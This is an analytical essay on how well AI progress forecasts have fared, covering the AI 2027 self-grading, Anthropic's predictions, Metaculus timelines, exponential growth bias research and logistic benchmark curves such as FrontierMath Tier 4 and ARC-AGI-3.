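Moravec revised his numbers in a 1998 essay, *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, putting the brain at 100 trillion operations a second and expecting cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves such a forecast by only five years, because ten is about 3.3 doublings. This makes the method look more reliable than it is, because the doubtful step is inferring ability from computing power, and revising the brain's speed doesn't test that step. Moravec allowed more time for the ability. In 1988 he expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, and that forecast is not due until 2038.

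In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and recent predictions looked much like the ones that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala were not surprised that expertise made little difference, since it tends to help where people get quick feedback on their judgments, and someone who predicts an event 20 years away gets none. The sample overrepresents people who expect AI soon, because they have more reason to publish a date. Still, the explanation fits the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where experts did better than superforecasters on benchmark questions with answers due within about three years.

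### How the authors of AI 2027 graded themselves

Forecasters can get feedback sooner by predicting intermediate steps. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over coding at the leading company early in 2027, speeds up AI research, and becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at every mental task, by the end of that year. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said that the whole team considered 2027 one of the most likely years, but that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo already had a later median when they published. Changing the scenario's dates would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland's own median was 2030 for a superhuman coder, which AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines as a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading company does, much faster and more cheaply.

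Early in 2026 the authors compared the scenario with events up to the end of 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In its simplest form, such a figure is a ratio of two periods:

pace = (time the scenario takes to reach the actual level) / (time that has really passed)

In the scenario, for example, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the story begins. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, or at one third of the scenario's pace. The project's own estimate of the pace for valuation was 44%, so it must have calculated the figure somewhat differently.

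In the scenario, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, about 32 months after April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would take 49 months and arrive in about May 2029. AI Futures Project also estimates mid-2029, or mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

The 65% figure depends on the method of averaging. The project averaged within categories and then across them, which gave results between 58% and 66%. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The project considers these higher figures less reliable because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. That reason is sensible, but the choice of average moves the date from late 2029 at 58% to mid-2028 at 84%.

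| Measure | AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | a rising curve | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| Speed-up of AI research through AI tools, end of 2025 | well above early 2025 | about what the scenario assumed for early 2025 |

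On SWE-bench Verified, which AI Digest's respondents also overestimated, *AI 2027* forecast a gain of 13 points from 72%, but the actual gain was 2.5 points. Yet *Checking in on AI-2027*, a rival grading from autumn 2025, put actual progress only about a month behind the scenario. The disagreement is partly due to scoring. Some companies also report results for a model that makes several attempts in parallel and submits the best one, and by that method the record was already about 80%.

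AI 2027's time horizon forecast has two grades because the published graph contained an error. At the end of 2025, the actual time horizon was slightly ahead of the super-exponential curve that the model really produced, but it was a third too slow compared with the curve on the graph.

The speed-up of AI research got the lowest grade, 17%, and it matters most to the scenario because everything after early 2027 depends on it. In comments on an article in the newsletter Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo and Lifland explained that they had mainly got the starting level wrong. They lowered their estimate for early 2025 after METR published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. Kokotajlo said the speed-up had grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower level. Because the grade is a ratio of periods, starting too low reduces it sharply. The measured pace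 is almost zero until the speed-up reaches the level where the scenario began. Nobody can observe the speed-up directly, so the estimates of both its starting level and its later level are educated guesses.

In August 2026 AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, with 75% as a working figure. It had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including a bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025, so only part of the rise from 65% is real improvement. Revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario, and valuations had roughly caught up with it. The worst miss was on public attention to AI. The Chinese government had also not merged the country's AI projects, which the scenario predicted for mid-2026.

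One prediction due now looks much worse than these averages. The model's central curve has AI completing tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, 80% of the time by the end of 2026. A rough estimate from METR's November results is seven to ten hours. That is 12 to 17 times shorter than predicted, a gap of about four doublings, which would take more than a year to close at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months. The estimate is uncertain, but progress on this measure was on schedule after nine months and seems to have fallen far behind after twenty. The predicted curve steepens over time, so its early part was the easiest to match.

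A reader of the Second Thoughts article similarly objected to the whole exercise. He argued that AI 2027 contains two stories, fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and a sudden leap afterwards, and that success with the first does not support the second. Kokotajlo thinks being roughly on track is informative, and he now uses the 75% as one guide to his own dates.

Those dates have moved both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model, largely because the group now expected smaller gains from AI tools before that point. Within about three months, the group reported that Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

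### Anthropic's two forecasts

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. These deadlines passed in September 2025 and March 2026. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, concluded in its autumn 2025 analysis *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that the 90% forecast had not come true, though it called the situation somewhat complicated.

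The forecast failed if Amodei meant all software, but in October 2025 he maintained that it was true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. That figure is self-reported and does not establish 90%, let alone "essentially all". The second half of the forecast is nearly impossible to refute because Amodei said only "may".

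Even if the forecast about AI-written code had clearly come true, it would have meant a smaller speedup for engineers than it seemed to. Redwood Research pointed out that Anthropic's employees reported working only 20% to 40% faster in late 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of the code they committed. Engineers do much besides typing code, and AI also writes a lot of throwaway scripts that nobody would have bothered to write before.

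Anthropic's other forecast was about what it calls powerful AI. Amodei describes this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. In March 2025, the company published two versions of the forecast. A post about its recommendations to the White House said that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, while the recommendations themselves said that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The post cited an essay by Amodei, but the essay says only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. The post's wording suggests a probability above one half, while the wording in the other two documents could mean one in four.

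Redwood Research assumed that Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 meant a probability of about 50%, and made it testable by listing what powerful AI would have to do. It would have to run AI research with practically no human help, do the remote part of scientific research at most companies, and perform the great majority of office jobs that people can do from home. The forecast is wrong if AI plainly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. Redwood Research put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

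The argument for that low number works backwards from March 2027. For powerful AI to exist by then, AI would have to fully automate research engineering by about December 2026. It would have to complete most engineering tasks that take a person many months by September, and most that take two weeks by June. METR's trend pointed to AI completing tasks that take a person about 16 hours, with 50% success, by the end of 2026. The analysis also assumed that models do about half as well on real engineering work inside AI companies as on METR's tasks, and it forecast that in December AI would typically manage tasks that take a person nearly a day.

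By the same rule of thumb, the 40 hours reported in November correspond to about 20 hours of work inside a company. The analysis had started from 1.5 hours in October 2025, and its forecast implied about 2.4 doublings by December 2026, whereas the reported figure implies about 3.7. Progress was therefore roughly one and a half times as fast as the sceptical analysis assumed, but its conclusion still held because progress was far slower than Anthropic's date required. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a later post by the same author, raises his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

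As of December 2026, Anthropic's forecast could still come true, though the earlier part of its window is almost over. No publicly known system comes close to what it describes. Recent models produced nothing useful even when METR asked them for new test designs, a routine part of AI research. A company could have an unreleased system that fits the description, but it would have to be far stronger than any publicly known one.

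### Why the Metaculus date moved away

Metaculus has long asked its users when "weakly general AI" will exist. Their median forecast moved later between 2025 and 2026, reaching August 2028 by late July 2026, while benchmark scores kept rising. On a companion question with a stricter definition, forecasters in December 2024 gave a 25% chance that AI would meet it by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031, according to Benjamin Todd's review *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025). By February 2026 both dates had moved two years later, to 2029 and 2033 (*Situational awareness a two year scorecard*).

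Some of this shift is automatic, because each year without the event rules out the earliest dates and moves the median of the remaining ones later. The 2024 forecasters put about 6 percentage points of probability on each year between 2027 and 2031. Suppose they also put 7% on the fourteen months that then passed without the event. Removing that 7% leaves 93%, half of which is 46.5%, so the new median would be the date by which the old forecast reached 53.5%. That date is about seven months after the old median, so the passage of time alone explains less than a third of the shift.

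The conditions for settling the question help to explain why rising scores did not pull the date forward. For "weakly general AI", a single system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test, a conversation in which judges can't tell it from a person, to the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver award
- score at least 90% on a set of sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret
- reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college admission test, having seen fewer than ten SAT papers in training
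- explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The question resolves when the last of these four conditions is met, so further progress on a condition that models already meet doesn't bring the date closer. Current models solve problems far harder than those on the SAT. But companies train them on so much of the internet that nobody can show they have seen fewer than ten SAT papers, and the Loebner Prize no longer exists. The stricter question also requires a robot that can assemble a detailed model car from its instructions.

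Forecasters may therefore have moved their dates as they realised that no company was likely to run these particular tests. That can't be the full explanation, because the AI 2027 forecasts also moved later during 2025, and their milestones involve neither video games nor model cars. The Metaculus median combines opinions about AI with opinions about whether anyone will run the tests, and Metaculus does not ask for the two separately.

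## Are people bad at judging exponential growth, and does that explain the errors?

People who expect rapid AI progress often blame overly slow forecasts on exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how large an exponentially growing quantity will become. Fifty years of experiments show that the bias is large. But in most of them, students or members of the public made quick guesses, while AI forecasters could study charts and use calculators. So the experiments alone can't show whether the bias made the AI forecasts too slow.

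### Guessing how a series continues

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend series such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, one number for each year. This series grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so it should reach 22,026 after another five years. Ninety percent of the subjects guessed less than half the correct value.

Two years later, Timmers and Wagenaar summed up those results in a rule in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. If a series grew by a factor of *g* each year, a typical subject continued it as if it grew by a factor of about g^0.2. For the series above, that is 1.2 a year instead of 2.7, which leads to roughly 400 instead of 22,026. When the subjects saw graphs instead of numbers, the exponent dropped from 0.2 to 0.04, meaning they predicted almost no growth.

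Timmers and Wagenaar then inverted the series so that growth appeared as decline. Population growth, for instance, can be expressed as a fall in the land available per person. They gave 35 students in Utrecht 30 seconds for each declining series. The median student's exponent was now between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students answered correctly. Students who predicted when a series would reach a given level did even better than those who predicted its value. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reports that showing people more past data did not help. It attributes the error mainly to people's estimates of the growth factor rather than to how they apply it.

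### Compound interest

Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman (2009) looked for the same bias in household finances, using one question from American surveys of 1977 and 1983. *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (Levy and Tasoff, 2016) reports that they found people with a stronger bias had more short-term debt relative to income, a smaller share of their assets in stocks, and lower net worth. A single question is a crude measure, though, and nobody paid the respondents for correct answers.

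Levy and Tasoff did pay for accuracy. They put questions about savings and interest to a representative sample of Americans, who answered online and could use calculators or ask friends. The researchers assumed that people compound only part of the interest. For a sum *P* that earns interest at a yearly rate *i* for *T* years, the value that a person expects is

P · [(1 + q·i)^T + (1 − q)·i·T]

where *q* measures accuracy. Someone with *q* = 1 compounds correctly, and someone with *q* = 0 adds the same amount every year. At 9% interest, one dollar grows to $2.37 in ten years, but a person with *q* = 0 expects $1.90.

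In the paper's 2012 working version, about a third of the sample had a *q* of zero, the median was 0.53, and 96% were below 1. Neither education nor a graph of $100 growing at the interest rate in question made a difference. In a separate laboratory experiment, subjects lost an average of $13.94 per question through their errors but would pay only $5.76 for the right answer, so most of them apparently had little idea how wrong they were.

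### Coronavirus cases, and ways to reduce the bias

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies conducted in the United States in the second half of March 2020. Each had more than 500 adult participants, according to a summary on the website Therapy Toronto. In the first study, people guessed the number of American cases on each of the past five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Because the task partly tested whether people had followed the news, it is weaker evidence about extrapolation than the Dutch experiments.

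The other two studies tested remedies. In the first, guesses improved partly after people read a three-sentence warning, which said that people wrongly imagine steady growth and that cases were doubling every three days. In the last study, participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days ahead. Those who predicted in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who guessed the final number at once.

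Wording can matter even more. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering. Each student received one of four versions of the same imaginary epidemic, which grew from 974 cases to about a million in 30 days.

| Growth as described | Question | Share who judged growth too slow | Median answer | Correct answer |
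|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | 90% | 15,000 | about 1 million |
| Doubles every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | 67% | 256,000 | about 1 million |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 42% | 30 | 30 |
| Doubles every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 21% | 30 | 30 |

The right answer of 30 days is also a month, so some students may have guessed it by luck. But the median student who knew the doubling time was also exactly right when the epidemic doubled every eight days and the answer was 80 days. Knowing about the bias did not protect students from it. The bias was also more common when growth was faster. *Intuition and exponential growth* reports that 65% of the students underestimated the number of cases at 9% growth a day and 90% did at 26%.

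The scale of a chart also affects how well people judge exponential growth. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found less bias on logarithmic scales, on curves without random scatter, and among people who knew more mathematics. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a study of 122 people during the pandemic, predictions were close to correct with logarithmic charts but far too low with ordinary ones.

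METR reports doubling times and fits its time horizon trend on a logarithmic scale, so forecasters who use its data see exponential growth in a form that greatly reduces the bias.

### The comparison with early 2020

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in his essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (September 2025) that AI sceptics are repeating a mistake people made in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. They see what AI systems get wrong today, he wrote, and infer that progress has stopped. The blog post *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* makes the same comparison. It cites press reports that called alarm premature because the virus had infected only 300 people outside China, and notes that anything that doubles twice a year grows a millionfold in a decade.

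The comparison is partly right. Three hundred cases become about 300,000 after ten doublings, so a small number of cases today is no evidence that the number will be small next month. Likewise, a list of tasks that AI fails at today does not show how many it will still fail at in two years. Predicting that it will still fail at them requires an argument about the rate of progress.

However, Schrittwieser describes a different mistake from the one in the experiments. The students in Utrecht could see that the numbers were changing, but they underestimated how fast the change would continue. Someone who concludes from the errors AI makes today that progress has stopped is confusing how capable AI is with how fast it is improving, which would be a mistake even if progress were linear. Experiments on exponential growth bias can't show how common that mistake is.

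The two kinds of growth also have different causes. Each person with a virus can infect others, so new cases rise in proportion to existing ones, as long as people behave the same way and few are immune. Nobody has found a comparable law for AI. A model that completes one-hour tasks does not by itself produce one that completes two-hour tasks, and developers must keep paying for chips, researchers and data.

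An epidemic also has a known ceiling, the size of the population. The United States had about 200,000 confirmed cases at the end of March 2020. If cases had kept doubling every three days, the rate Lammers and colleagues gave their subjects, they would have exceeded the country's population of about 330 million in about 32 days. Any forecaster could therefore tell that growth had to slow by early May, although the timing of an epidemic's peak is hard to predict. Nobody knows how much AI capability is left to gain, so sceptics can't name a level at which the trend must stop. Optimists also can't identify a mechanism that will keep it going until it reaches that level. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* concedes that the case for continued growth is weaker for AI than it was for Covid and that progress may level off, but still concludes that extremely rapid growth in AI capabilities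 is fairly likely.

Covid is also only one case, and people chose it because they remember how it ended. A fair test of the method would include outbreaks that looked alarming for a few weeks and then died out. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, Kucharski suggests writing predictions down before the outcome is known, because people who fail to imagine exponential growth tend to forget that they failed. AI forecasting tournaments have recorded predictions this way, so their records allow a better test than memories of 2020.

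### Do the AI forecasts fit the bias?

The misses on MATH, MMLU, company revenue and the time horizon were all in the direction that the bias would cause. Expertise doesn't rule the bias out, since *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a research review, notes that it occurs even among people with advanced mathematical training. But anything that makes forecasts too slow would cause misses in the same direction. The superforecasters who underestimated progress on MATH also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, by a factor of about thirty. People who generally struggle to imagine fast growth would be unlikely to make that mistake.

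The largest misses did not involve exponential series. The record on MATH had barely moved until the day it jumped to 50.3%, so forecasters could not have missed the jump by extrapolating earlier growth too slowly.

Revenue and the time horizon did grow exponentially. AI Digest's respondents expected the revenue of three AI companies to grow 3.4-fold in 2025, but it grew nearly fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, they predicted about four-fifths of the growth, whereas the typical subject in the 1975 experiment predicted one-fifth.

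The bias also has little effect over one year. If a quantity doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. Someone who assumes it grows by the same amount every four months expects it to grow fourfold, half the true figure. In Schonger and Sele's epidemic, which doubles ten times, the same mistake gives an 11-fold rise instead of a 1,024-fold one. The bias could therefore badly distort ten-year forecasts while hardly affecting one-year forecasts.

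LEAP's spring 2026 survey allows a closer check because each group forecast both METR's time horizon at 80% success at the end of 2026 and the date when that horizon would reach eight hours. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. If a group ignored compounding altogether, it would expect the horizon to keep growing after 2026 by the same number of hours a month as it forecast for the rest of 2026.

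| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Eight hours reached if growth is linear | Group's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2028 | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2029 | 2037 |

The superforecasters' answers fit linear growth, so they could reflect either the bias or a considered view that the trend would slow. The experts and the public gave dates later than even linear growth implies, which ignoring compounding can't fully explain. Schonger and Sele's results suggest that asking for a date should reduce the bias, yet these dates seem to imply slower progress than the forecasts in hours. The medians come from separate questions, so they need not match exactly, but the public's answer is eight years off.

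Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast is an even clearer case, because she extrapolated an exponential trend. She predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and thought anything below 15 hours unlikely, whereas linear growth at the 2025 rate would have given only about 11 hours by November. She compounded correctly, but her forecast was still well below the 40 hours reported in November.

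### Other reasons for slow forecasts

Cotra used too slow a growth rate because she started from the average since 2019. At the 2025 pace, which was one doubling every 3.7 months by METR's later figures, the same calculation would have given a little over 40 hours. Most of the LEAP experts' shortfall for 2026 could have the same cause, since their median matches METR's old doubling time of seven months. But they may have known the recent pace and expected it not to last.

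Out-of-date starting values are easier to establish as a cause of the errors. Outdated figures in AI Digest's survey account for about two-fifths of the error in the revenue forecast and could explain half of the error on Cybench, the set of hacking tasks. Such errors need no psychological explanation, and in a fast-growing field a figure only a few months old can make a forecast much less accurate.

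Some forecasters may have been cautious on purpose. Fansher and Adkins (2022), who studied forecasts of the pandemic, point out that it can be reasonable to expect steep growth to slow, because many exponential curves turn out to be the early part of an S-curve. A subject who refuses to believe that an index will rise from 148 to 22,026 may understand the arithmetic but doubt that anything real grows like that. If so, some of what experimenters count as bias is a sensible guess about the world. Deliberate caution wouldn't explain why so many people get compound interest wrong, because the stated interest rate determines how fast the money grows.

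Caution of this kind should produce wide forecasts. Someone who thinks a trend might break lowers their median forecast but still leaves a good chance that the trend continues. Cotra did this to some extent, giving a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. But the Hypermind forecasters considered the 2022 scores on MATH and MMLU very unlikely. Limits on how wide their forecasts could be partly explain this for MMLU, but probably not for MATH.

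Some evidence supports Schrittwieser's claim that people judge from present failures. When the best score on FrontierMath was still 2%, the median respondent to AI Digest's survey forecast a score for the end of 2025 that OpenAI's o3 exceeded within weeks. People who answered after OpenAI announced o3 forecast much higher scores. Part of the difference was good use of new information, but the earlier answers show how closely people tied their forecasts to what systems could do that month, even though few of them were sceptics.

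Forecasters can also underestimate progress because a test looks too hard for AI to do well on soon. At least one person called the MATH dataset pointless for this reason when it came out, and some of AI Digest's respondents justified their Cybench forecasts by saying the tasks were hard, without mentioning the trend. Written reasons are better evidence of what forecasters were thinking than the direction of their errors, but only a few forecasters gave any. How hard a test is for people is also a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. In the Hypermind contest, progress on competition mathematics was years ahead of the forecast, while progress on recognising objects in slightly altered pictures, which most people find easy, was slower than predicted.

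## Why do scores on a hard test stay near zero and then rise within months?

The best AI score on a test can go from almost zero to nearly full marks in a year and a half even if the underlying ability grows at a constant rate. In Epoch AI's model, steady gains in ability produce an S-shaped (logistic) curve of scores because the logarithm of the odds of success, measured in logits, rises in a straight line. A score of 5% is about −2.9 logits, 50% is 0 and 95% is about +2.9.

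Suppose the best systems start at 0.5% on a test, and their odds of solving a task then grow by a factor of 1.65 each month (a gain of half a logit).

| Month | Logits | Score | Gain over the next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.3 | 0.5% | 0.3 points |
| 5 | −2.8 | 5.8% | 3.4 points |
| 10 | −0.3 | 42.7% | 12.4 points |
| 15 | 2.2 | 90.1% | 3.6 points |
| 20 | 4.7 | 99.1% | 0.4 points |

The score takes about five months to rise from 0.5% to 5%, then about twelve to rise from 5% to 95%. At first, nearly all the tasks are far too hard for the systems, so a small improvement in ability lets them solve very few more. In the middle, many tasks are only slightly too hard, and the same improvement lets the systems solve a lot of them. Near the top, few unsolved tasks remain, so the score rises slowly again.

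How fast scores rise also depends on the test. By Epoch's figures, a one-point gain in the index raises scores by about 0.2 logits on the ARC-AGI puzzles and about 0.08 on WeirdML. If ability rises by 15 index points a year, scores take a little under two years to rise from 5% to 95% on ARC-AGI and nearly five years on WeirdML. Scores should rise more abruptly on a test whose tasks are all about equally hard than on one that mixes easy and very hard tasks.

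### Misreading the bottom and the middle

In the example, the score rises by 0.3 points in the first month. A forecaster who saw only that month and assumed a constant rate would expect the score to take about 24 years to reach 95%, but it takes 16 and a half months.

A score of exactly zero is even less informative. On a test of 48 problems, a system with a 0.01% chance of solving each one will almost certainly score zero, and a system with a 6% chance will still score zero about one time in twenty. If systems improve by half a logit a month, the second system is thirteen months ahead of the first.

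A straight line extended from the middle of the curve predicts progress that is too fast. At 50%, the score is rising by 12.5 points a month, so the line reaches 100% four months later. The real score is 88% by then and takes another five months to reach 99%. Extending the early, nearly exponential part of the curve overestimates the score by even more. Starting from 5.8%, the exponential reaches 100% in under six months, when the real score is only about 51%.

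AI Digest's forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems, seem partly to reflect this mistake. Some respondents expected the quick rise that occurs in the middle of the range, but the record was already at 71.7%, past the steepest part. Slower gains near the ceiling can't explain the whole error, because the median forecast of 88% implied a gain of about 1.1 logits and the record rose by only 0.5.

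### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. It began with 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to henry's (2026) article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

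| Date | System | Original problems | Corrected set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | about 5% | |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 40% | about 78% |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | about 76% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | | about 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | 97.6% |

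The best score on the original problems rose by 2.9 logits in ten months, or about 0.3 a month. This was slower than in the worked example, but the curve had a similar shape. The best score gained about 3.5 points a month from July to November and nearly 5 a month from November to May, although the gain in logits did not speed up.

Scores in the two columns are not directly comparable because Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7 in June 2026 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post that relies partly on a secondary leaderboard, compares the same systems before and after the correction. The AI co-mathematician's score rose from 48% to about 76%, although the system had not improved at mathematics. The record appears to rise by 50 points between May and September, but more than half of that comes from the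 correction.

Other changes matter less. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows that Epoch gave models ten times as much text to work with from November 2025 and reran only some recent ones. The 48% came from a system that AgentWiki describes as several cooperating agents, and it ran without the computing limits applied to the others. Tech Jacks Solutions, which reported the 40% for GPT-5.5 Pro, could not confirm whether Epoch or OpenAI had run the test. The starting score is also uncertain, since 5% of 48 private problems is two or three solutions. Grok 4 solved one, and connection errors affected eight of its attempts.

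Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives no evidence that OpenAI's access to some of the benchmark's problems inflated its models' scores. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original private problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, a difference that is not statistically significant.

### ARC-AGI-3

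Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much faster. The test consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, but the best model at the test's release in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

That figure does not mean that Opus 4.6 solved one game in 200. The score for a level is

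s = (h / a)²

where *h* is the number of moves a typical successful person needs and *a* the number the AI needs, with a cap for AIs that do much better than people. Taking twice as many moves as a person earns 25%. ARC Prize stops an AI at about five times the human number, so the lowest score for a finished level is about 4%, and a model at 0.5% could have finished as many as an eighth of the levels, by weight. Later levels also count for more. An AI that played the first of five levels as well as a person and then got stuck would score 6.7%.

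By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%. In September, less than six months after the test's release, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. If we treat these scores like success rates, the record rose by more than one logit a month, over three times as fast as on FrontierMath.

All these figures come from ARC Prize's plain harness, the software that connects a model to the games and determines what it can remember between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's memory features, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertised that score. News coverage then compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the plain harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out the mismatch when correcting its earlier report. With the plain harness, the score rose from 7.8%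 for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

Some of the very low early scores may reflect poor memory more than poor reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the plain harness discarded a model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in that result, but ARC Prize had seen something similar before the release. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored zero with the plain harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built by hand. On another game, it scored zero with both. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether better software would raise it at once.

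Models may also have improved faster on this kind of puzzle than in general. ARC Prize believes that developers trained them, whether on purpose or not, on material resembling the first two versions of its test, because Gemini 3 used the test's code for colours in its reasoning without being given it.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers were arguing about sudden rises years before either test existed, but they were comparing small models with large ones rather than one month with the next. In 2022 Srivastava and colleagues found that scores on some tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, stayed flat and then jumped as models got larger. Wei and colleagues examined these "emergent abilities" in more detail the same year. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that emergence depends heavily on how researchers grade the answers, and that a jump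 by one measure can be a smooth rise by another. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) summarise the exchange in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*.

The scoring of ARC-AGI-3 shows how a score can stay near zero and then rise quickly. An AI that plays five-level games as efficiently as a person, but has only a 30% chance of passing each level it reaches, would have an expected score of 4%. At a 60% chance the score would be 19%, and at 90% it would be 69%. The first 30-point increase in the chance of passing a level adds about 15 points to the score, and the second adds about 50.

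Later work suggests the jumps largely average out across tasks. According to Pimpale and colleagues, Owen (2024) found that the computing power used to train a model predicts its combined performance on BIG-Bench but not its performance on individual tasks. Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that a single measure of general ability explains about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores.

A smoother measure helps a forecaster only if somebody thinks of it before the jump. The jump still matters, because someone who wants a finished program gets little from one that is 90% right.

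Grading can't explain every case. The first ARC-AGI test appeared in 2019, and language models that answer without reasoning at length still did poorly on it in 2026, after years of growth in size and training data. Reasoning models scored much higher in late 2024 because developers had found a different way to train and use language models. Anyone who had assumed in 2020 that the low scores were the start of a smooth rise would have waited more than four years for a large gain.

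### Forecasts that researchers have tested

The logistic relation can serve as a forecasting method. Pimpale and colleagues first extend ability in a straight line, then convert it into a score:

z = c·x + d

y = σ(e·z + f)

Here *x* is a model's release date or the logarithm of its training compute, *z* is its ability and *y* is its benchmark score. One measure of ability was the model's Elo rating, which comes from people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The other was the first principal component, the single number that best summarises a model's results on several benchmarks. Another approach predicted *y* directly from *x*, without using *z*.

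They tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks by fitting the curves to older models and predicting the scores of the best newer ones. The typical errors, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Ability measure | Prediction from compute | Prediction from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts that used a measure of ability as an intermediate step were more accurate when based on release date than on compute, perhaps because release dates also capture improvements in algorithms. An error of eight points is tolerable in the middle of the curve, but at the bottom it is too large to distinguish a score of zero from one that has clearly begun to rise. Some of the predictions also reached only two months ahead, which made them easier to get right.

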